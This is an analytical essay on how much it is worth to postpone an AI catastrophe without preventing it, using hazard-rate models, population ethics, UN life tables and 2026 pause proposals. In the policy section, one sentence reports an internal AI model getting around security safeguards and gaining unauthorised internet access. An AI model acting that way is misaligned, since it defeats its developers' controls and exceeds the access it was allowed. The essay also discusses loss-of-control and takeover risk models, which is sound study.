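# The value of postponing an AI catastrophe without preventing it

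## What it means to postpone a catastrophe without preventing it

Postponing a catastrophe means making it happen later than it otherwise would, while preventing it means making sure it never happens. Plans for dealing with dangerous artificial intelligence often don't distinguish between the two, since slowing AI development might end the danger, reduce it, or only delay it. The main fear is that people would lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms them at practically every mental task, and that everyone would die. People disagree about how likely this is. The value of a delay is a separate question, which a very simple case can isolate.

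Suppose a catastrophe will kill everyone 10 years from now. Nobody can prevent it, but somebody can postpone it to year 30. The first ten years are the same either way, the twenty extra years are ordinary, and dying in year 30 is no worse than dying in year 10. What are the twenty extra years worth, and to whom?

Suppose Ana is 30 today. With the delay, she dies at 60 instead of 40. Her grandfather is 90 and will almost certainly die before year 10 anyway, so the delay does almost nothing for him. Ben, who is born in year 12 and dies at 18, exists only because of the delay. People who would have been born after year 30 if there were no catastrophe never exist, with or without the delay.

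The value of postponing a catastrophe is easily confused with how bad human extinction would be, which calls for a different comparison. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) discusses an argument that extinction at any particular date can never be much of a tragedy, because if humanity had not died out then, the same cause would have wiped it out slightly later. He likens this to Jeff McMahan's example of a young woman who absentmindedly steps in front of a bus and is killed. Perhaps, if she had not died then, the crash would still have injured her so badly that she died a few weeks later. Compared with that alternative, her death deprived her of only a few weeks of life, which can't be right. McMahan's remedy is to imagine that the crash never happened, and Mogensen recommends doing the same with the causes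 of extinction.

Imagining away the cause of extinction makes sense when asking how bad extinction is, but not when deciding whether to pursue a delay, because the cause would still be there in year 30. So a person can consistently think that extinction in year 10 would be an immense loss and that postponing it to year 30 would recover only a small fraction of that loss.

### Three things that "buying time" can mean

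A time-buying strategy is any plan whose main effect is to delay dangerous AI or the catastrophe it might cause. Ana's case is pure postponement, in which the date of the catastrophe moves but its eventual probability doesn't change. Most people who want to buy time hope the delay will also lower the eventual risk, because researchers or governments will do something useful with the extra years. The most ambitious version is a delay that ends in prevention, which removes the risk permanently.

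A little algebra shows how the three are related. Let *p* be the probability that AI kills everyone if it arrives in year 10, and *q* the probability that it does so if it arrives in year 30. Let *D* be the value of the twenty years in between and *F* the value of everything after year 30. Assume that a world which gets through the arrival of AI is safe from then on, and set aside whatever good the AI itself might have done in those twenty years. Without the delay, the expected value of the period after year 10 is (1 − *p*)(*D* + *F*). With the delay it is *D* + (1 − *q*)*F*, because everyone who would have reached year 10 now gets the twenty years for certain. Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the delay:

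*pD* + (*p* − *q*)*F*

If a delay only postpones the catastrophe, *p* equals *q*, so the second term is zero and the delay is worth *pD*. In the running case, *p* and *q* are both 1, so the delay is worth *D*. If twenty years of research reduced *q* to 0.6, the delay would be worth *D* + 0.4*F*. If the research reduced *q* to zero, the delay would be worth *D* + *F*.

If *F* is a thousand times *D*, then lowering the eventual risk by a single percentage point is worth ten times as much as the twenty years. If *F* is zero, the twenty years are the only benefit. *q* could also be larger than *p*, for instance if a badly run pause handed the technology to less careful developers. The second term would then be negative, and the delay could do harm overall.

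Hardly anyone campaigns for pure postponement under that name, but its value matters because a strategy of delaying AI to allow safety research still delivers *pD* if that research achieves nothing and *q* remains equal to *p*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for a global ban, the philosopher Nick Bostrom mainly models delays that lower the risk, with the probability of disaster at launch falling gradually as safety work advances. His model also includes cases where safety work makes little or no progress, and in those cases waiting for a safer launch has little benefit.

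### Hazard rates, and why a lasting risk adds up

The catastrophe in the running case has a date, but real dangers seldom do. They are usually described by a hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, through two years 0.99 × 0.99, and through a hundred years 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 63%. This is lower than the 100% given by adding up the hundred yearly risks, because each later risk applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Over five hundred years the chance passes 99%.

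If the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year, the expected wait, *W*, is 100 years. One year always passes, and there is a 0.99 probability that the catastrophe still hasn't happened, in which case the expected remaining wait is again *W*. So *W* = 1 + 0.99*W*, which gives *W* = 100. In general, the expected wait is one divided by the hazard rate. There is a 50% chance that the catastrophe comes within 69 years, but the possibility of much longer waits raises the average to 100. Bostrom applies the same calculation to an individual's death. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly death rate of about 0.07%. If that rate never rose with age, they would live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

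Not every risk accumulates like this. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The disease carries a small chance of death every day, which adds up for as long as the patient delays the operation. The operation carries a large chance of death, but only once. A state risk, like the disease, builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. A transition risk, like the operation, occurs once, when the world moves from one condition to another. Launching superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the distinction comes from Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "step risk". Toby Ord calls it "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

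A permanent cut in the hazard rate can also be pure postponement, even when the cut is large. Suppose a government permanently halves a constant 1% yearly hazard. The expected wait doubles from 100 years to 200, but the eventual probability of catastrophe remains 1, because any constant hazard above zero is certain to end in catastrophe if it continues forever.

If the danger is temporary, the same reform can prevent a catastrophe rather than only postpone it. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which technology creates a high yearly risk for a period and the risk then falls to almost nothing. If the 1% hazard lasts for a century and then stops, the eventual probability of catastrophe is 63%, and halving the hazard brings it down to 39%. The reform therefore prevents the catastrophe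 for good in nearly a quarter of all possible futures. Someone who looked only at the first few decades could not tell whether the danger was temporary or permanent.

### Whose years count, and how much

The values of *D* and *F* depend on one's ethical view. The approaches below all add up how well people's lives go, though some philosophers have looked for other reasons to want a later end. We use Ana and Ben as the example for each approach. For simplicity, we assume that every year either of them lives is equally good and that neither would die of anything else before year 30.

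On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. The delay gives Ana twenty more years and Ben eighteen, for a total of 38 life-years, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. Ben's years count as much as Ana's, even though he would never have existed without the delay. People born in later centuries count equally too, and Greaves and Tarsney give 10^16 as a typical low-end estimate of the number of future lives to expect. Those people don't affect the value of a pure postponement, because they would not exist with or without it. They do matter when postponement is compared with spending the same effort on prevention.

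On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through what they do to particular people, and adding happy people is not in itself an improvement. Ana's twenty years therefore count in full, while Ben's eighteen don't count in favour of the delay, because without it he would never have existed to miss them. The strictest version is presentism, on which only people alive at the time of the choice matter. Bostrom takes this standpoint in his paper when he considers only the interests of existing people. The person-affecting view is more plausible if it holds that adding Ben makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good as it was either. Mogensen, following John Broome, shows why a world with Ben can't be exactly as good as a world without him. If eighteen good years for Ben and eighteen slightly better ones were each exactly as good as his never existing, they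 would be exactly as good as each other, but the slightly better years are plainly better.

Either of the views above can be combined with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. At 3% a year, a life-year lived ten years from now counts for 0.74 of a life-year today, and one lived thirty years from now counts for 0.41. Ana's twenty extra years, which run from year 10 to year 30, add up to about 11.1, and Ben's eighteen to about 9.6. Someone who holds the total view and discounts at 3% would value the delay at 20.7 present life-years instead of 38, and a presentist with the same rate would value it at 11.1. Bostrom separates two motives for discounting. One is the worry that a person may not live to enjoy a late benefit, which a model should handle through its death rates. The other is pure time preference, which means caring less about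 what happens later. Anyone who puts both into the discount rate of a model that already includes death rates counts the chance of dying twice.

### Forecasts and pause proposals at the end of 2026

The question of delay became practical in 2026 because forecasters predicted that very powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought, and proposals to slow or stop its development reached legislatures and AI companies.

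The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than do without it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. The forecasts shortened much more on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

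Their main evidence came from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to imply that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

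These dates are for capabilities, and turning one into a date for a catastrophe requires judging how dangerous the capability is. Not everyone expects transformative AI so soon. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argued that it is likely a decade away, though he was speaking before METR's estimate came out.

Policy discussions often refer explicitly to buying time. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to slow down enough to be safe (*We Must Pace the Frontier,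 Part 2*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). It will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on better ones. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

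Others want to ban superintelligent AI, and by early September there were bills to do so in both the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The permanent ban is an attempt at prevention, but if it did not hold, it would be only a delay. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats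 eye oversight*, thinks could help AI legislation advance. Sanders and Casar were still promoting their bill on 1 December, when safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) objected that Amodei's slowdown would still allow dangerous progress.

Opponents of a pause object to what enforcing it would require and to its effect on the risk. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training frontier models, the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued to Sanders in September that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) quotes his question, "Pause to do what?"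 In the notation above, Patel thinks *q* might well be larger than *p*.

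## First step: fix what the delay changes and what it leaves alone

Two dates, year 10 and year 30, define the running case, but they don't determine what else the delay changes. One person may picture AI arriving twenty years late, while another pictures it arriving on time and staying under control for twenty years longer. They should value the delay differently, even though they agree on the dates.

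### What moves along with the catastrophe

Suppose AI kills everyone as soon as somebody launches it. A treaty that postpones the launch to year 30 also postpones the catastrophe, and no benefits are lost because the AI would have produced none. If catastrophe isn't certain, the treaty also postpones any good the AI would have done. Ana may wait twenty years for a cure she needs in year 15, and that loss has to be subtracted from the value of the delay.

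Now suppose companies launch the AI in year 5, it is very useful, and it would escape human control in year 10. Better security contains it until year 30. This delays the catastrophe without delaying the benefits, so Ana gets the cure as well as her twenty extra years.

An attempted delay can also fail to postpone the catastrophe at all. If one country stops building AI but another still launches it in year 10, everyone dies at the same time as they would have without the halt. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who wants to pace a leading AI company without letting a rival overtake it. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. On that estimate, a halt by the leader alone would delay the catastrophe by roughly one year, and a twenty-year delay would require the rivals to halt too.

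The extra years may carry other dangers. Natural ones hardly matter, because Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or less than 1 in 5,000 over twenty years. Human-made dangers could be larger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a figure of about 0.1% a year for today, or 2% over twenty years. Even if dangers unrelated to AI were that large, they would reduce the expected extra time in the running case only from 20 years to about 19.8.

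Other dangers matter far more when AI might go well. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, and a good outcome would end the other dangers too. Waiting twenty years at 0.1% a year then raises the total chance of catastrophe from 50% to 51%, so the delay isn't a pure postponement, even if AI is exactly as dangerous in year 30 as in year 10. If *D* is the value of the twenty years and *F* is the value of everything afterwards, the delay gains half of *D* and loses about 1% of *F*, so it does harm overall if *F* is more than about fifty times *D*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a trade-off of the same form, in which delay gives more time for safety research but lets more risk accumulate from everything else.

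### Does progress bring the end with it?

Ord considers the opposite of a delay, in which all kinds of progress, from science to moral norms, jump a year ahead of where they would have been. People at every later date then live as well as they would otherwise have lived a year after it, which looks like a lasting benefit because life has generally been getting better. Ord objects that humanity's future is finite, so the value of the jump depends on what happens at the end.

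Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15. After the jump, the first remaining year is worth 2 instead of 1. If an asteroid will strike after five years whatever people do, the five years are now worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. People lose a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 6. Economists call an end date like this exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the process.

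Suppose instead that the end comes from a technology that people invent in the fifth stage of their progress. The jump brings that invention forward too. They get years worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, and then they die. The good years come sooner, but the total falls by 1 because people skip the year worth 1. This end date is endogenous, meaning that it depends on the progress itself.

The sun burning out or a supervolcano erupting would be an external end, while nuclear war or running out of resources too early would be an internal one. Ord argues that historical evidence of progress making life better can't settle whether progress is good overall, because it leaves open whether the same progress also brings the end closer. He thinks economists have missed this problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward.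 He doesn't claim to know which kind of end humanity faces, and he doesn't conclude that progress is bad.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats a delay as a negative advancement, and the natural way to fill the gap is with a period in which quality of life stays at today's level. In the five-year example, if a one-year delay also moves the end back a year, the yearly values are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 16 in total, a gain of one year at present quality. If the end stays fixed, they are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 11 in total, because the extra year at present quality displaces the best year.

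In the running example, the delay postpones the catastrophe, so it adds twenty years of life at today's quality. If the catastrophe still came in year 10, slowing down would add nothing.

People who aren't sure whether the end date is fixed can weigh both possibilities, using *e* for the probability that it is. Suppose the final years would be ten times as good as present ones. Advancing progress by a year always loses one present year, worth 1, and with probability *e* it gains a final year, worth 10. The expected gain is 10*e* − 1, which is positive when *e* is above 10%. Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. A one-year delay is worth 1 − 10*e*, so someone who gives the fixed end even odds should expect the delay to lose the equivalent of four present-quality years. The calculation assumes that the high quality lasts until the very end, because the final year is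 the one gained or lost.

### Which years the delay adds

In his longer treatment, Ord represents humanity's future as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the value of life at each moment on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the total value. In his terms, an action can shift the curve sideways (an advancement), compress it sideways (a speed-up), raise it by a fixed amount (a gain), or raise it by a fixed percentage (an enhancement). Each of these changes has an opposite that matters here.

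A pause shifts the quality curve later, while a general slow-down stretches it. Suppose the quality of a year would rise steadily from 1.0 now to 1.2 in year 10, when the catastrophe comes, and three plans would each delay the catastrophe to year 30. Pausing everything today adds twenty years worth 1.0 each, or 20 in total. Running everything at a third of its normal speed spreads the ten years of progress over thirty, which adds twenty years at the average quality of 1.1, or 22 in total. Pausing just before the catastrophe adds twenty years worth 1.2 each, or 24 in total.

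No real plan would pause everything. A treaty on AI would leave medicine, farming and most of the economy free to improve, so the added years could be better than today's. Ord treats advancing some kinds of progress relative to others as a different kind of intervention, because it can change the curve's shape as well as its timing.

The quality of each year affects the sum too. If enforcing the delay made life 5% worse for all thirty years, it would cancel out the equivalent of 1.5 of the twenty good years gained. The loss would be larger if a ban needed the surveillance state that Max Hodak warned of. The delay would also make other reforms more valuable, since one that makes every year 1% better adds the equivalent of a tenth of a good year if humanity has ten years left and three tenths if it has thirty.

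The philosopher William MacAskill points out that Ord's framework changes considerably if value comes from using up a fixed stock of resources, because the speed of progress then doesn't affect the total. That would undercut the case for a delay if humanity were going to use up the stock either way. In the running case, the catastrophe comes long before the stock runs out, so the people of years 10 to 30 use resources that would otherwise have gone to waste.

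### How the risk responds to waiting

An end date is a simplification, and Ord sketches three ways to replace it with probabilities. These involve a survival curve, which gives the chance that humanity still exists at each date, and a hazard curve, which plots the hazard rate over time.

A hypothetical world faces a 2% risk of catastrophe in one year and a 10% risk in the next, after which it is safe. Its chance of surviving both years is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%. A one-year pause before the first year could affect that chance in any of the following ways.

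| Response to the pause | Meaning | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| The survival curve shifts | People run each risk once, a year later than before | 88.2% |
| The survival curve stays fixed | The dangers come on the same calendar dates | 88.2% |
| The hazard curve shifts | The added year carries its own 2% risk | 86.4% |

A shifting survival curve represents transition risk, a shifting hazard curve represents state risk, and a fixed survival curve represents an outside danger such as an asteroid. In the running example, the added years are safe by assumption, so shifting either curve gives the same result. The results would differ if the added years were dangerous.

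AI development probably involves both kinds of risk. According to Gan, an AI model in use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs, while training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Spreading the same progress over more months therefore increases the risk from models in use but doesn't change the risk from training.

Gan quantifies this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than on measurements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to dominating top experts at virtually all mental tasks, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. If safety research achieves nothing, restricting the computing power for capability research so that the same progress takes 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in this scenario.

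A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything. The early models are not very dangerous, so pausing at that stage adds little risk. The company's stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster when work resumes. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model in place by then is dangerous. If computing power did not grow, a pause in which nobody learned anything would only add exposure to risk.

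The benefit of the early pause depends on assuming that doubling the speed of progress exactly doubles the monthly danger of taking new steps. If the danger grew faster than that, rushing to catch up could cancel the benefit. Bostrom lists an overhang of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire. So even if safety research during a delay is useless, the delay can raise or lower the eventual risk rather than only postpone it.

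### When going faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes a human-made catastrophe less likely in the long run. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Since technology passes through each level once, the total risk depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people spend there. Spending fifty years in a stretch of development with a 1% yearly hazard gives about a 40% chance of catastrophe, while spending twenty-five gives about 22%. If civilisation stops partway for good, the hazard continues every year and catastrophe is eventually certain.

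This argument works only if the dangerous period ends. The hazard must fall towards zero quickly enough that its sum over time stays finite. If it settles at even 0.1% a year, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard will eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. In their account, the hazard first rises with new technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow rich. In their main model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, which in the standard formula means an exponent above 1 (they use 1.5).

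With those settings, and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today, humanity's chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe forever is about 65%. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, twenty years of standing still at today's hazard would lower it by about 1.3 points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive if any risky technology already exists.

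They also show that the argument fails if protection improves with time, regardless of the state of technology. Faster progress then brings the dangerous inventions before the protection is ready, and in their example a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Many supporters of slowing AI believe something like this about safety research, which they expect to take more years than faster AI development would leave.

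Transition risk also weakens the argument. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the yearly danger, people face twice the danger for half as long, and the total risk doesn't change. If the danger rises faster than the speed, acceleration makes things worse unless better safety policy offsets it. The model also has a planner who balances consumption against safety correctly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes them on transition risk but still concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". That goes further than the 2024 paper, which calls the effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous.

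Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, which is the most important limit on applying their work to the running case. When that chance is 100% at any speed, their main result can't be used to decide whether people should prefer a catastrophe in year 10 or year 30. They do note that if catastrophe is certain, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

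### A checklist, and the commonest error

Anyone valuing a delay should write down answers to these questions before doing the sum. The answers for the running case follow each one.

- Does the delay really move the catastrophe, or would something else cause it on the original date? It moves, from year 10 to year 30.
- Which benefits of AI come later as a result? None, because AI kills everyone when it arrives.
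- What other dangers continue during the wait? None.
- How good are the extra years? As good as today's.
- How likely is the catastrophe once the wait is over? As likely as before, which is to say certain.

The most common error is to answer the last question with "as likely as before" and then count the benefits of safety research anyway. Suppose *F* is a thousand times *D*. Pure postponement is worth *D*. If someone also assumes that researchers would use the twenty years to cut the risk by a modest five percentage points, the value rises to 51*D*. The additional 50*D* comes from the safety research, so arguments about the worth of Ana's extra years can't justify it.

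The research may well succeed, but the five points then need separate evidence of what the researchers would do and why it would work on the AI of year 30. Opponents of a delay can make the same mistake in reverse. They may accept for the sake of argument that the risk stays the same, and then object that a pause would hand AI to less careful developers, which would change the risk.

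## Adding up the years gained by people alive now and people born during the delay

In the running case, Ana gains twenty years and her grandfather gains almost nothing. Everyone else alive today gains an amount in between, depending mostly on age. A presentist counts all of these gains, which total more than 100 billion life-years. Counting people not yet born raises the total by an amount that depends on which version of the person-affecting view one holds.

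### The sum with a constant death rate

The simplest estimate uses the same annual death rate for people of every age. Bostrom subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result to an average of 40 remaining years. When the death rate is constant, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so 40 years implies a rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year.

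At that rate, a person's chance of still being alive after *t* years is e^(−*t*/40), or 78% after ten years and 47% after thirty.

Now suppose a catastrophe is certain to come in year *T*. It takes nothing from people who have already died of something else. Anyone still alive loses 40 years on average, because people with a constant death rate never age and always have 40 years ahead of them. Seen from today, the catastrophe therefore costs each person 40 × e^(−*T*/40) years, and leaves them with

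40 × (1 − e^(−*T*/40))

That is 8.8 years if the catastrophe comes in year 10 and 21.1 years if it comes in year 30, so the delay is worth 12.3 years to the average person. The world has 8.3 billion people, according to UN projections for 2026 in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), so together they gain about 100 billion life-years.

Preventing the catastrophe would give each person alive now the full 40 years instead of 8.8, a gain of 31.2 years. The delay is worth 39% of that gain, so a presentist would prefer a guaranteed delay to a one-in-three chance of prevention.

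If the catastrophe were delayed further, to year 100, people alive today would get an average of 36.7 more years, or 92% of what they would have had with no catastrophe. Only 8% of them would still be alive when it happened. So for a presentist, a long postponement is nearly as good as prevention, even though the catastrophe still kills everyone alive at the time.

### What real ageing changes

Real death rates rise steeply with age. The yearly chance of dying is 0.16% at age 30, 1.03% at 60 and 5.86% at 80, according to GeoRank's *life expectancy* tables, which draw on the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. If everyone had a constant 1/40 chance of dying each year, about 207 million people would die in the first year, whereas Statistics Times gives 63.6 million deaths for 2026.

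Applying the UN death rates to the number of people in each age group improves the calculation. The percentages in this table are shares of the years people would have lived without a catastrophe.

| Catastrophe comes in | Years each, constant death rate | Years each, UN life tables |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 8.8 (22%) | 9.6 (21%) |
| Year 30 | 21.1 (53%) | 25.9 (58%) |
| Year 50 | 28.5 (71%) | 37.3 (83%) |
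| Year 100 | 36.7 (92%) | 44.8 (over 99%) |
| Never | 40 | 44.8 |

On these figures, the delay is worth 16.3 years per person, or about 135 billion life-years in total, a third more than the simple formula gives. The delay is also worth 46% as much as prevention, rather than 39%.

Part of the difference is that people have more life left than Bostrom's shortcut suggests. Life expectancy at birth includes the risk of dying in childhood, which most people alive today no longer face, so a 30-year-old can expect to reach 78, not 74. The rest comes from when people die. About 92% of those alive today would live to year 10 and about 70% to year 30, so many more of them would be alive for the added years than a constant death rate implies.

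Gains vary widely around the average, depending on age. A 10-year-old gains 19.6 years from the delay. Ana, who is 30, gains 18.9 years after accounting for her chance of dying of something else first. A 60-year-old gains 11.4 years and an 80-year-old gains 1.7. Ana's grandfather, who has about an 8% chance of reaching 100, gains two months.

Ageing also makes the curve flatten sooner. With a constant death rate, postponing a catastrophe from year 100 to year 120 would still be worth 1.3 years to each person alive today. In reality, almost all of them will be dead by year 100, so the delay would be worth practically nothing to them.

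The tables assume that death rates stay at their 2026 level, so ordinary medical progress would raise all the figures somewhat. Weighting years by health would lower them. GeoRank reports a healthy life expectancy at birth of 62.1 years, compared with a total life expectancy of 73.8 years. Health weighting would lower the figures for prevention more than those for the delay, because the years that only prevention adds come after year 30, when people alive today will be older and sicker.

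### Putting a price on a day

An informal forum estimate puts a dollar value on added life using figures from GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. GiveWell estimated that another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, or one for every $10,000. The forum post converts this to roughly $0.50 per day of life. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, delaying it by a day gives about ten billion people a 10% chance of one more day. That is a billion expected days, worth about $0.5 billion.

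In the notation used earlier, this is *pD*, with *p* = 10% and *D* = one day for everyone. With 8.3 billion people instead of ten billion, the answer is about $0.4 billion. In the running case, where the catastrophe is certain, a day would be worth about $4 billion, and the 135 billion life-years gained by people alive today would be worth about $25 trillion.

The $25 trillion figure should raise doubts about the price of $0.50 per day of life. As someone replied to the original estimate, GiveWell's figure reflects which projects need money and has little to do with how much a day of life is worth. Rich countries often spend thousands of dollars to extend a life by a day. GiveWell can find days at $0.50 because some cheap ways of saving lives still lack funds. If people discovered many ways to delay AI by a day for half a billion dollars, charitable funding would run short and donors would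 have to be choosier.

The price is useful for the narrower purpose of comparing a delay with other donations. A donor who has half a billion dollars, puts the risk at 10% and has a reliable way to buy one day's delay would add about as many days of life by buying it as by giving the money to GiveWell's charities. But no reliable way to buy a delay is available. The estimate also ignores what people lose by waiting if the AI would have been safe, which is the more likely outcome if the risk is 10%.

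In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) estimated the cost of reducing the risk of extinction, rather than delaying extinction. He wanted to know whether such work is worthwhile for someone who gives no weight to creating happy people. He multiplied 7.6 billion people by 32.5 remaining years each to get 247 billion life-years at stake. He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that spends $1 billion a year to cut that risk by a hundredth, to 0.99%. He estimated a cost of between $1,500 and $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200.

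That is about $25 a day, or fifty times GiveWell's price. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is probably not the best buy on a person-affecting view but is still a good one, and compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. His estimate of 32.5 remaining years per person was too low. He subtracted a mean age of 38 from life expectancy at birth, but the UN age groups for 2026 give a mean of about 34, and this method understates remaining life whatever mean age is used. At 44.8 years each, 8.3 billion people have about 372 billion life-years left, which would cut his cost per life-year by a third.

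The assumed risk matters far more than that correction. One commenter on Lewis's post supposed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would reduce it from 10% to 9.9%. That comes to $125 per life saved. Lewis expected most disagreement about his result to be over how large the risk is and how easily money reduces it, rather than over ethics.

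### Why counting deaths gives the wrong answer

Counting deaths instead of years can make a delay look worthless or even harmful. The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* is an example. (An e/acc, or effective accelerationist, wants technology to advance as fast as possible.) The writer, who had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, asked whether a ten-year pause would save lives.

The author assumed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive in 40 years without a pause, that 60 million people die each year until then, and that a safe AGI would end death. Without a pause, 2.4 billion people die while waiting, and a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die adds 0.8 billion expected deaths, for a total of 3.2 billion. With a pause, 3 billion die while waiting. The author guessed that the pause would halve the risk to 5%, which adds 0.4 billion expected deaths, for a total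 of 3.4 billion. The pause therefore results in 200 million more expected deaths.

The result is sensitive to the assumed reduction in risk. The pause adds 600 million ordinary deaths, which is 7.5% of 8 billion, so it would break even if it lowered the risk by 7.5 percentage points instead of 5. A commenter pointed out a deeper problem by asking whether a pause that only delayed certain extinction by ten years should count as 600 million extra deaths with no benefit, even though people would gain 80 billion years of life.

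The author accepted the conclusion. If the universe had to end in either 100 or 200 years and the population kept growing, the author would prefer 100, because a later apocalypse would cut more lives short. If the population were the same at both dates, the author added, the timing would hardly matter.

In the running case, everyone alive today dies with or without the delay. Counting only their deaths therefore gives the delay no value, even though it gives them 135 billion more years of life. Counting everyone's deaths makes the delay look very harmful. About 132.5 million babies are born each year, so moving the catastrophe from year 10 to year 30 adds about 2.65 billion deaths.

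Each birth leads to one death, so counting deaths amounts to counting births. By this measure, curing a five-year-old achieves nothing, because the child still dies eventually, and a disease that made everyone infertile would be a great benefit. Deaths were a passable measure in the author's original sum only because the author assumed that a safe AGI would abolish death, so anyone who lived long enough would never add to the total. Under pure postponement everyone still dies, and the total doesn't measure how long people live.

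Demographers face the same problem with epidemics. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* cites a calculation by Goldstein and Lee, who supposed that COVID-19 would kill a million Americans, or about 0.3% of the population. Those who died would have had an average of 11.7 years left, compared with 45.8 for Americans as a whole, so the epidemic would take only about 0.08% of the population's remaining years. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, so it would take many more years of life per death.

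### Which unborn people count

The forum post raises the serious question of how many young people it would be acceptable to create during a delay and then kill so that people alive now can have more years.

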